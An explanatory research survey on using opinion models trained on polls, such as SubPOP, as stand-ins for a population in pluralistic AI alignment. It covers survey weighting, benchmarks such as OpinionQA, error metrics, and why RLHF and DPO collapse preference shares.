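# Survey-trained opinion models as stand-ins for a population in aligning AI assistants

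## What a survey-trained opinion model is and what it would stand in for

A survey-trained opinion model is a language model fine-tuned on the results of opinion surveys to predict what percentage of a named group would choose each answer to a question. Researchers mostly build these models with pollsters in mind, but a model that estimates public opinion on demand could also stand in for the public in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to behave as people want them to. Developers would consult the model instead of people when they train or test an AI assistant.

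Survey-trained opinion models are trained on ordinary polls. In October 2022 Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, asked 5,098 adults whether legalising same-sex marriage was good or bad for society. *About six-in-ten Americans say legalization of same-sex marriage is good for society* reports that 80% of Democrats and people who lean Democratic said it was good and 19% said it was bad. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 43% said it was good and 55% said it was bad. These percentages are each group's response distribution, which is the share of the group that chooses each answer.

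Pew offered four answers, from "very good" to "very bad". Across all adults the shares were about 36%, 25%, 18% and 19%. Among adults with no more than a high school diploma they were 26%, 25%, 20% and 24%. "Very good" was the modal (most common) answer in both groups, but 37% of all adults took a negative view, compared with 45% of the less educated group. A model that had learned only modal answers would not capture this difference.

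### Whose answers, and what the assistant should do with them

An assistant's reference population is the group of people whose answers it is meant to match. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, count the need to choose this group in advance as a limitation, since nobody has settled who it should be for a general chatbot such as ChatGPT. It could be the citizens of one country, the people who use the product, or everyone. A survey narrows the choice because pollsters have to sample a particular population. Pew, for example, samples adults in the United States. It recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses, then weights the answers so that the sample matches the adult population on gender, race, education, party and other traits.

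A model of the whole public can be accurate overall and still be wrong about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a hypothetical example with two groups of equal size, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages correctly predicts 50% for the whole population but is off by 60 points for each group.

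Once a developer has a reference population, they must still decide what the assistant should do when people in that population disagree. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims, all of which the marriage question can illustrate.

Under Overton pluralism, an assistant replies to a question with the range of reasonable views on it. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. For example, the assistant would explain why many Americans think legal same-sex marriage is good for society and why many others think it is bad.

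Steerable pluralism is the aim that a model faithfully represent whichever perspective or group a user asks for. If a user asked for the view of a typical conservative Republican, the assistant would give a negative answer, since 66% of that group did in Pew's survey.

Distributional pluralism is the aim that a model give each answer as often as the reference population does. With American adults as the reference and a thousand users asking the question, the assistant would say "good" about 610 times and "bad" about 370 times. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

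$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where *x* is the question, *y* an answer, *g* the chosen group, *M* the model and *H* the humans. They add that the right-hand side is itself an estimate, because it comes from a sample.

The three aims can conflict. Sorensen and colleagues point out that an assistant pursuing the last aim, matching frequencies, will often voice a harmful opinion if that opinion is common. They also think this randomness is undesirable wherever a developer needs tight control over the model's behavior, as in customer support.

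A survey-trained opinion model is designed to be distributionally pluralistic for whichever group its prompt names, but the assistant need not be. A developer who wanted an Overton-pluralistic assistant could use the predicted shares to decide which views have enough support to include in a reply. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling for this purpose, with a minimum threshold of support. A developer who wanted a steerable assistant could check whether its answers on behalf of Republicans are close to the predicted Republican distribution.

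### Three jobs for a stand-in

The 2024 roadmap predates the best-documented survey-trained opinion model. Its proposals concern survey data and simulated raters more generally, but they show where such a model would fit.

A survey-trained opinion model could supply a target for the assistant to match. Sorensen and colleagues call training a model on survey data from the relevant population promising, though they are unsure how far the effect would generalise to new questions and subject areas. Pollsters can ask only a limited number of questions, and an opinion model could extend the target to questions that no survey has included, if its predictions are accurate on them.

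An opinion model could supply **feedback** during training. Developers commonly train assistants on ratings from people who are not a representative sample of any public. Sorensen and colleagues describe an alternative in which a developer chooses a jury to represent some population and treats each juror as a function that takes a question and a reply and returns a score. A "welfare function" combines the scores into a single number, and training pushes the assistant to raise it. Choosing the welfare function is a value judgment. Averaging the scores gives a utilitarian objective, while taking the score of the least satisfied juror gives one in the spirit of John Rawls. Estimating each juror precisely could take a great deal of data, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest grouping jurors by a salient trait such as nationality. An opinion model could help here because it already predicts by group,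 but it would need some adapting. A model trained on surveys predicts answers to multiple-choice questions, so somebody would have to turn "is this a good reply?" into a question of that form.

Testers could also use the opinion model to evaluate a finished assistant, by asking the assistant questions and comparing its answers with the distribution the model predicts. Sorensen and colleagues are more cautious about evaluation than about training. They write that simulated jurors may be necessary for alignment, but that human annotators would ideally validate the evaluation.

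*Prompts to Proxies* (2025) comes closer to combining these ideas. It describes a method that selects a small set of model-based agents whose combined preferences represent a target survey population, and presents the method as a contribution to pluralistic alignment.

### Survey results as test sets

Researchers can compare language models with the public using published survey results directly, without an opinion model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists two datasets as the widely used benchmarks for this comparison.

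The first to appear was OpinionQA. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built it from 15 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel, the same panel that answered the marriage question. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions, with response distributions for the American public as a whole and for 60 demographic groups. Many later papers use a subset of about 500 questions from 14 of the polls, selected because groups disagree strongly about them. Some call this subset "OpinionQA" without qualification, although its scores aren't comparable with scores on the full set.

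GlobalOpinionQA does the same across countries. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combines 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs. One question asks people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. In the United States, 41.2% of respondents chose the economy, compared with 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. The Anthropic assistant tested in the paper gave that option a probability of 1.35%.

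Santurkar and colleagues describe their dataset as a probe and warn developers against optimising for it indiscriminately, since exactly matching the opinions of the American population may not be desirable. Anyone who uses an opinion model as an optimisation target has to answer that warning.

### How SubPOP trains a model to predict a group

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of a survey-trained opinion model. Its dataset, SubPOP, has 3,362 questions and about 70,000 pairs of a group and its response distribution. The training set has 3,229 questions from American Trends Panel surveys, excluding every survey that OpinionQA draws on. The other 133 questions, held out for testing, come from the General Social Survey, which a different institution, NORC at the University of Chicago, designs and runs. The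 dataset covers 22 groups, each defined by a single trait: region, education, gender, race or ethnicity, income, party, ideology or religion.

Suh and colleagues give three reasons for training on surveys. Survey data always links an opinion to the kind of person who holds it, which ordinary internet text rarely does. Pollsters also correct their samples to represent the population, while the text that language models learn from over-represents some people. Finally, surveys record how opinions divide within a group, so a model can learn the group's disagreements as well as its most common view.

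A training prompt identifies a group with a background question and its answer, for instance that the respondent lives in the South, and then asks a survey question. Suh and colleagues give the example of a question about how likely it is that a woman will lose a job or promotion to an equally or less qualified man. The options run from A for "very likely" to D for "very unlikely", with E for a refusal to answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researchers can use its probabilities for the letters A to E as the predicted response distribution. Training adjusts the model to narrow the gap between this distribution and the group's actual survey responses.

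The measure of the gap during training is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_H \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_{a} p_H(a)\,\log\frac{p_H(a)}{p_\theta(a)}$$

Here $p_H(a)$ is the share of the group that chose answer *a*, and $p_\theta(a)$ is the model's probability for it. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Training minimises the average of this sum over all pairs of questions and groups.

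Suppose that a group divides 20/45/25/10 over four ordered answers and the model predicts 10/40/35/15.

| Answer | People | Model | Contribution to KL divergence | People, running total | Model, running total | Gap between totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | +0.139 | 20% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 45% | 40% | +0.053 | 65% | 50% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 25% | 35% | −0.084 | 90% | 85% | 0.05 |
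| 4 | 10% | 15% | −0.041 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The contributions add up to a KL divergence of about 0.067. It is called "forward" because the human distribution comes first in the formula. Each answer is therefore weighted by the share of people who gave it, and the divergence rises steeply when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. If the model had given the first answer 1% instead of 10%, that answer alone would have contributed 0.60.

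Most of the gain from training depends on using the whole distribution of answers. When Suh and colleagues trained the same model (Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta) to predict only each group's most common answer, its error on OpinionQA was 0.163, only slightly below the 0.173 it had before training on survey data. Training it to predict the share of each group choosing each answer reduced the error to 0.106.

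Models tend to favour options partly because of their position in the list, which distorts opinions read from answer letters. To avoid this, *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) uses free-text answers, which a second language model sorts into the survey's categories. The sorting introduces its own error, since it agreed only moderately well with a human expert (a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement).

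### What an error of 0.10 means

The error figures above are Wasserstein distances. KL divergence ignores the order of the answers, which is a problem for scales. In an example from Santurkar and colleagues, the whole public answers "a great deal". A model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is nearly right and one that puts it all on "not at all" is badly wrong, but a measure that ignores order would rate them the same. The Wasserstein distance measures how far along the scale answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. For ordered answers it is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals, so the example in the table gives 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.30, meaning that answers would have to move an average of 0.30 of a step.

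Papers differ in whether they then divide this distance by the greatest possible distance. Santurkar and colleagues do, which on a four-point scale means dividing by three, so 0.30 would become 0.10. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise divides by nine on a ten-point scale. *AlignSurvey* (2025), a benchmark for language models on social surveys, reports distances as high as 2.13, which can't have been divided this way because the result would never exceed 1. For this reason alone, figures from different papers are often not comparable.

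Suh and colleagues give the formula in scale steps, with no division, in their appendix, but the size of their results suggests that they may have divided in practice. They report that guessing equal shares for every answer is off from the real distribution by 0.178 on average. If measured in steps, that would be surprisingly small for an average over 22 groups and some 500 contentious questions, because even on the marriage question, which divides Americans fairly evenly, the distribution for all adults is nearly 0.3 steps from equal shares. An error of 0.10 is about as large as the one in the worked example if they divided, and about a third as large on a four-point scale if they did not. Comparisons between methods within their paper hold either way.

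### How well SubPOP works

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned four base models, which are language models that developers have not yet trained to follow instructions and satisfy raters. They compared the fine-tuned models with persona prompting, which tells a model in its prompt to answer as a member of a group, with no further training. Each range below covers the four models, with the best-performing prompt for each.

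| Average Wasserstein distance from the survey | OpinionQA (about 500 questions) | General Social Survey (133 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Best prompt | 0.138–0.173 | 0.160–0.206 |
| After fine-tuning on SubPOP | 0.094–0.106 | 0.096–0.121 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Persona prompting did poorly. For the smallest model, the best prompt scored 0.173, hardly better than giving every answer an equal share. Fine-tuning cut the error substantially for every model, including on the General Social Survey, whose questions come from an institution that supplied none of the training data. The abstract reports a reduction of up to 46% relative to the best alternative, but the reductions in the paper's results table are somewhat smaller, at 32 to 40% on OpinionQA and 34 to 42% on the General Social Survey.

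The bottom row shows the lowest error that can be expected of any predictor. Suh and colleagues drew a thousand new samples from the original respondents and measured how far each sample's answers were from the original ones. That distance comes only from chance in who is sampled. The fine-tuned models' distance from the survey is still about three times as large. The lowest expected error is high for small groups, at 0.079 for Hindus against 0.012 for White Americans, because Pew interviewed few Hindus and its own estimate for them is imprecise.

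A model can also get better at identifying the most common answer while still predicting the distribution of answers poorly. Suh and colleagues tested Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that fine-tunes several models on text from different communities and combines their answers. It got the most common answer wrong 55.6% of the time, compared with 72.7% for persona prompting. Yet its Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA was 0.285, much worse than the distance from giving every answer an equal share.

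A stand-in would have to handle groups and topics outside its training data, and the results on this are encouraging but uneven. The training data had no age groups, but fine-tuning closed about 45% of the gap between persona prompting and the human floor for the four age groups tested, nearly as much as for groups in the training data. The gain was smaller for Orthodox Christians (30%) and for people in the "other" racial category (28%). On guns, the subject of one OpinionQA survey but of none in the training set, the smallest model's error fell only from 0.191 to 0.145, compared with a fall from 0.159 to 0.053 on trust in science.

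A model could lower its error by learning to predict Americans in general, without using the group named in its prompt. Suh and colleagues checked for this by comparing the model's predictions for one group with the real answers of another. People with neighbouring levels of education give similar answers, and people with distant levels give less similar ones. The fine-tuned model reproduced this pattern across six levels of education although it was trained on only two, while the model without fine-tuning did not.

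Starting from a base model helped. Post-trained models, which are trained to follow instructions and satisfy raters, tend to put most of their probability on a single option. With persona prompting, the chat version of Llama-2-7B scored 0.308 on OpinionQA, far worse than giving every option equal probability. Fine-tuning on SubPOP brought its score to 0.109, almost the same as the fine-tuned base model's, but on the General Social Survey it still did worse than that model, scoring 0.148 compared with 0.121.

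More data would probably help, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of the data produced 72 to 78% of the total improvement. Suh and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that a dataset 25 times larger would reduce one of their models' error to about 0.07, still more than twice the human floor.

All these scores compare answers one question at a time, so they don't show whether the predicted answers fit together across questions as real people's do. The paper also leaves open how the model would handle combinations of traits, such as young Black Republicans, and how it would keep up as opinions change.

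They offer SubPOP as an aid to survey design, not as a way to align an assistant, and they describe pluralistic alignment as a similar but different problem. A researcher could pilot a questionnaire on the model, find out which groups to over-sample, and rehearse the analysis before paying for the real survey. The researcher would then see the model's errors when the human answers arrived. A developer who used the model as a stand-in for a population would have no such check unless they also ran the survey.

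## The case for a representative survey as the source of the public's values

Developers already train assistants on people's opinions. The argument for using surveys begins with who those people are.

Most assistants learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare an assistant's replies and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), these people are paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors. Their shared working conditions can make them err in the same direction, so a thousand labels may hold less information than a thousand independent opinions. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Anthropic's annotators were largely white crowdworkers, and that OpenAI, when it trained GPT-3, picked annotators who agreed with one another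 at a high rate (76%). Picking for agreement gives cleaner data but removes much of the disagreement that a pluralistic assistant is meant to reflect.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) calls such pools convenience samples, meaning they contain whoever was easy to recruit. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists as open questions who supplies the data and how many people it would take to represent a population. Survey researchers have worked on both questions for decades.

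### How a survey represents a population

A probability survey draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, such as all home addresses, so everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. Suppose a pollster draws 1,000 people from a population of a million adults to estimate what share supports a policy. Each adult has a one-in-a-thousand chance of selection, so each person drawn represents a thousand adults. Not everyone replies, and suppose that people with less education reply less often.

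| | Share of adults | People drawn | People who replied | Share of replies | Weight | Support among those who replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school diploma or less | 40% | 400 | 100 | 25% | 1.6 | 50% |
| More than high school | 60% | 600 | 300 | 75% | 0.8 | 30% |

Without weighting, 140 of the 400 replies, or 35%, are from supporters. But the less educated group makes up 40% of adults and only 25% of the replies. The pollster corrects for this by giving each of its members a weight of 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 and everyone else a weight of 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. With 50 supporters in the less educated group and 90 outside it, the weighted number of supporters is 50 × 1.6 + 90 × 0.8 = 152, which is 38% of 400.

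Santurkar and colleagues write the general rule as

$$D_H(q) = \sum_{h \in H} w_h\, F(h, q), \qquad \sum_{h \in H} w_h = 1$$

where $F(h,q)$ is the answer that person *h* chose for question *q*, $w_h$ is that person's weight, and $D_H(q)$ is the resulting response distribution. Since the weights have to add up to one, the pollster in the example would divide each of them by 400.

Because weighting counts some people twice as much as others, the 400 replies are only about as informative as 357 equally weighted ones, which gives a margin of error of roughly five points either way.

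A developer could weight hired raters too, but nobody knows how likely a given person was to join the pool, and most people had no chance of joining. Weighting also does little for a group that is nearly absent from the pool. Santurkar and colleagues note that InstructGPT, the feedback-trained model family that preceded ChatGPT, had almost no raters aged 65 or over. Weighting them up to their true share, more than a fifth of American adults, would make a handful of people represent tens of millions.

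### Whose opinions the models of 2023 reflected

The best-known evidence that the choice of raters matters comes from Santurkar and colleagues, who introduced OpinionQA and put its questions to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They named no group in the prompt, so the probabilities a model gave to the answers reflected its default opinions. They then scored how closely each model's opinions matched those of the American public as a whole and those of each of 60 groups, with 1 as a perfect match.

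All 60 demographic groups were closer to the general public in their opinions than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-trained models came closest to people who were liberal, well paid, well educated and often not religious. This profile is similar to that of the InstructGPT raters, who were mostly young, Southeast Asian or white, and college-educated. Every model was a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people, Mormons and frequent churchgoers.

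The raters may have caused the shift, since the models resemble them, but the study can't confirm this because it didn't vary the raters. AI21's feedback-trained model stayed close to the base models, so human feedback doesn't always move a model this way.

Human feedback also narrowed the range of answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Its answers matched the most common opinion among liberals and moderates much better than they matched the actual spread of opinion in either group. Telling models to answer as members of a group modestly improved the match with most groups' opinions, but the models still matched the same groups worst.

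### What later studies find

Those nine models are obsolete, and research on their successors has mostly used other measures. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises several earlier studies. In one, Rozado (2024) gave 24 models eleven political orientation tests, and most of the answers were left of centre. In another, the software company Promptfoo (2025) tested leading models on 2,500 political statements and placed all of them left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 the closest to neutral.

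How far left models lean may depend on the kind of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested 66 models on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire about general policy positions, and on questions from real Swiss referendums. On Smartvote, the models agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and they stood significantly to the left in 9 of 13 policy areas. On the referendum questions, which came with concrete trade-offs and counterarguments, they agreed most with two parties nearer the centre. Testing on Smartvote alone would have exaggerated how far left these models lean on concrete proposals.

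Models still differ from many people on religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that models' answers to everyday ethical questions generally lacked religious references. The researchers also asked 1,125 people how relevant religion was to each question, because leaving religion out is a failing only where people would have expected it to be mentioned.

These studies support the claim that current assistants have a political lean, at least on questionnaires. None of them repeats the 2023 comparison with 60 demographic groups, so the findings on older and widowed people are still based on earlier models.

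### What a trained model adds to the survey

A developer who accepts all this could train an assistant directly on published survey results, but there are several reasons to put an opinion model between the two.

Surveys cover few of the questions that users bring to an assistant, but an opinion model can give a response distribution for any question written in survey form. SubPOP's results on unseen surveys support using a model this way, though its gains were much smaller on guns, a subject missing from its training surveys. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model on Pew's results and found that how well training on one topic carried over to another depended on how closely people's opinions on the two were related, as with politics and trust in institutions. The predictions are therefore likely to be worst on the questions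 furthest from anything pollsters have asked.

Surveys measure small groups imprecisely. A sample of 1,000 includes about 20 people from a group that makes up 2% of the population, and an even split among 20 people has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. Wu and Bodhwani point out that combining traits makes the problem worse, because far fewer respondents share an age band, a gender and a religion than share any one of them. An opinion model can use information from other questions and similar groups to improve its estimates for small groups. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains a model on both the response distributions and how they change from one background to another. Across five surveys, the model's estimates were closer to the true shares than its training sample was, and the method cut the amount of real survey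 data needed by up to 69%. On that evidence, the best approach is to use a model to refine the results of a small survey, which still requires running the survey.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou et al., 2026) prompted models to answer as people from 59 countries and found that they simulated the populations of richer and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. The models were not trained on surveys, but the result suggests that a stand-in built on a general language model may be least accurate for the people pollsters also reach least.

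An opinion model is also quick to consult, because the probabilities it assigns to a question's answer letters give the whole response distribution at once. Jian and colleagues used this technique to cover 2,420 demographic groups for every model and setting they tested. Collecting repeated written answers would have been slow, and surveying people far slower. Training an assistant can take many thousands of judgments, and pollsters could not run a new survey for each one.

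Finally, an opinion model keeps minority opinion in view because it estimates the share of people who would choose each answer. If developers reward whichever reply most raters prefer, training pushes the assistant towards that reply whether 55% or 95% of them preferred it. Close divisions are common. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in GlobalOpinionQA, a cross-national dataset, no answer gets more than 60% in 56.8% of country-question combinations.

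### Low response rates

Critics can point out that surveys are themselves unrepresentative, because most people don't answer them. Real polls have much lower response rates than the 40% in the example above.

Weighting corrects only for the traits pollsters weight on, and only if the people who reply resemble nonrespondents with the same traits. Suppose 60% of the 300 less educated adults who ignored the invitation would have supported the policy, compared with 50% of the 100 who replied. Support would then be 57.5% in the group and 41% among all adults. The weighted estimate would still be 38%, and nothing in the survey would reveal the error.

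*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) notes that polls underestimated support for Donald Trump in 2016 and 2020. It suggests that language models trained on news, social media and other public text may have access to a broader sample of opinion than pollsters can reach. But people who write online select themselves too, and nobody knows their chances of selection or can weight them. A survey-trained opinion model learns the pollsters' weighted shares as if they were the truth, so it would reproduce any error in them. Election results revealed the errors about Trump, but there will be no election result to check a poll about gender roles or privacy against.

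Defenders of surveys can answer that hired raters represent the public even less well. A hired rater pool has no response rate only because nobody tried to invite the public. Pollsters' election errors are usually a few percentage points, while the 2023 models differed from the public by about as much as the two American parties differ on climate change. Raters' answers aren't necessarily firmer than survey answers either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of them aren't genuine preferences. Non-response is a good reason to give survey shares wide margins of error, but not to prefer hired raters.

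### Estimating opinion without survey answers

Another objection is that training on surveys may be unnecessary. Wu and colleagues at Amazon estimate national response distributions without any opinion data. Their method, Demographic Pluralism, uses an ordinary language model and public statistics on a country's population. They illustrate it with a question put to Belgians about whether Germany has too much, too little, or about the right amount of influence in the European Union.

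The method always uses age and gender as traits, and a language model picks any others that seem relevant, in this case education and religion. It then forms every combination of these traits and multiplies their population shares to estimate each group's size. By this estimate, Christian men aged 15 to 64 with higher education make up 11.2% of Belgians. Multiplying assumes that the traits are independent, which they often aren't, so a language model removes combinations that it judges implausible.

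For each remaining group, a model writes a short persona and several opinions that person might hold. "Pieter", who represents the group above, has two opinions, one that Germany is too dominant and another that its influence is about right. The method pairs each opinion with the survey question and records the model's probability for each answer. It averages these probabilities within each group and then across groups. A question for one country uses about 32 groups and 88 opinions on average.

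Wu and colleagues compared the method with survey-trained methods on 1,191 questions that were new to all of them. The scores are Jensen–Shannon distances, which are zero when two distributions are identical and grow as the distributions overlap less. These scores can't be compared with the Wasserstein distances reported for SubPOP.

| Distance from the survey (lower is better) | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
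|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the country | 0.327 | 0.417 | 0.394 | 0.406 |
| Fine-tuned on survey shares | 0.217 | 0.362 | 0.539 | 0.314 |
| Demographic Pluralism | 0.292 | 0.272 | 0.270 | 0.281 |

Demographic Pluralism did better than the model fine-tuned with Cao and colleagues' 2025 method in three of four cases. In a smaller test on 19 countries, it also beat *Prompts to Proxies*, which learns weights for its simulated agents from survey results, on all four models. Its distances were 0.265 to 0.291, compared with 0.290 to 0.360 for *Prompts to Proxies*.

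The comparison doesn't settle whether survey training is worthwhile. Its lowest distance by far, 0.217, came from a survey-trained model. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B left it further from the surveys than a plain prompt did, but that looks more like a failed training run than a limit of survey data. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on 730 questions, against SubPOP's 3,229, and didn't include SubPOP in the comparison.

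They also read answer probabilities at a "temperature" of 0.1, which exaggerates the probability of a model's most likely answer. A prediction of 45/35/20, for example, becomes about 92/7/0. Averaging dozens of such readings can still recover a spread of opinion, but a single reading can't. If the fine-tuned models were also read this way, some of their error came from the method of reading.

It is also unclear whether the method's success depends on population statistics. Wu and colleagues tried weighting the groups by size and got slightly worse results than when they counted every group equally (0.275 against 0.268 on Qwen2.5-7B, across the full dataset). Generating several opinions per group mattered far more. With only one, the distance rose from 0.211 to 0.314 on the countries for which they had individual survey records. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports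 similar evidence. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, answered five Pew questions as a set of American personas, and on three of the questions 97 to 100% of the personas chose the same answer. In a related test, reweighting personas to match a survey's mix of sex, age, education and region barely helped.

The filter for implausible groups also removes real people. Across the dataset, it discarded nearly half of the combinations the population statistics allowed. In the Belgian example, the 29 remaining groups include Muslims of working age with secondary schooling or less, but none with higher education and none over 65. A random sample would give the excluded people the same chance of selection as anyone else. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can exclude valid minority groups, and say the method's estimates shouldn't replace surveys or consultation with the people affected.

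### Who argues for survey-trained models as a target

None of these works makes the whole case. Sorensen and colleagues come closest to advocating it, since they call training on survey data promising, but they had no survey-trained opinion model to recommend. Jo goes further in practice by training a model's own answers to match the answer shares in Pew's surveys, which cut the average Wasserstein distance on unseen questions from 0.22 to 0.13. But the model has only a billion parameters, and it learned directly from the survey rather than through an opinion model. A second model, which Jo trained to match answers from the game show *Family Feud*, lost its creative ability.

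Others use surveys only to measure. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models with World Values Survey results from 13 combinations of country and language. In a policy brief on their 2023 study, Santurkar and colleagues say they don't explore whether or when people should want models to match human opinion. Suh and colleagues built SubPOP for opinion research.

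Some of the support comes from related experiments. Sana and colleagues found that ratings from a panel matching the American population on seven traits brought small models closer to principles that a representative panel had chosen, but the ratings were of replies, not answers to a poll. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trained models on 594 descriptions of basic human values and tested whether the effect extended beyond the questionnaire. The researchers wrote the descriptions, so the training did not draw on any population's answers.

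There is direct evidence that rater pools are unrepresentative and that fine-tuning on surveys improves predictions of survey answers. The conclusion that training on these predictions would improve an assistant is an inference, because none of these researchers trained an assistant on an opinion model's predictions and then asked the public whether it represented them better.

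## How survey shares are used to train an assistant

Ordinary preference training pushes an assistant towards the most popular reply, even when the ratings come from a perfectly representative sample. Replacing hired raters with such a sample would therefore not give a developer an assistant that matches the public. To preserve survey shares, the developer has to change the training method.

### Why ordinary preference training loses the shares

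Suppose that raters compare two replies, A and B, and 60% prefer A. RLHF begins by fitting a reward model, which gives each reply a score *r*. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

A 60% preference corresponds to a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405, between the scores. No information has been lost yet, since anyone who knows the gap can work back to 60%.

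The shares disappear in the next step, when training adjusts the assistant to earn a higher reward. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because an assistant that chases reward without limit ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Training therefore maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

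where $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the assistant gives reply *y*, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ is the starting model's probability, and *β* is the weight of the penalty. The assistant that scores best on this objective has the odds

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

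If the starting model is equally likely to give either reply and the weight is 0.1, the odds of reply A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the assistant gives reply A 98% of the time.

| Weight of the penalty (*β*) | Starting model gives A 50% of the time | 20% of the time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 65% | 92% |
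| 0.1 | 98% | 94% | 99% |

The trained model gives A 60% of the time only if the weight is 1 and the starting model gave both answers equally often. At that weight, a starting model that already gave A 60% of the time would end up giving it 69% of the time, because training would count the public's preference twice.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call the extreme case "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. With no penalty, a 51% preference is enough to make the assistant give the majority's reply every time. They also show that the distortion remains even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly, so more or better raters would not remove it.

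Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains on raters' comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives DPO's implicit reward as *β* times the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which rearranges into the solution above. This reward is also poorly calibrated for replies that the starting model almost never gives, which may well include unpopular opinions.

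Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty, which adds the entropy of the assistant's distribution to the expected reward and so favors spreading probability over many replies. The best solution then makes each reply's probability proportional to $e^{r}$, which gives 60% regardless of the starting model. On real text, they had to restrict the method to replies that resemble natural language. It reduced the divergence between the assistant and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, so most of the gap remained.

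Raising a model's temperature after training flattens its probabilities and so counters the sharpening, but it worked less well than fine-tuning on survey shares when Jo tested it on OpinionQA with a small instruction-tuned model. The best single temperature for all questions left the average Wasserstein distance at 0.17, compared with 0.13 for fine-tuning. Temperature cannot change the order in which a model ranks the answers, so it can't correct a ranking that differs from the public's.

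### What comparisons cannot reveal

Another weakness of pairwise comparisons is that, with more than two replies, a developer who has only the comparisons may be unable to tell apart two publics with different favourites. No choice of penalty can fix this. Suppose half the public ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie, and B is nobody's favourite. If half the public instead ranks them B, A, C and the other half ranks them C, A, B, every comparison is still a tie, but B is now the favourite of half the public.

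Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for what they call population-proportional alignment, meaning that the assistant should give each reply roughly as often as it is somebody's first choice. Comparisons between replies can still put an upper limit on each reply's share of first choices. Anyone whose first choice is reply A must prefer A to every other reply, so A's share of first choices can be no larger than the share of people who prefer it to its strongest rival. Kim and colleagues calculate this limit for every reply and train the assistant to give replies in proportion to the limits.

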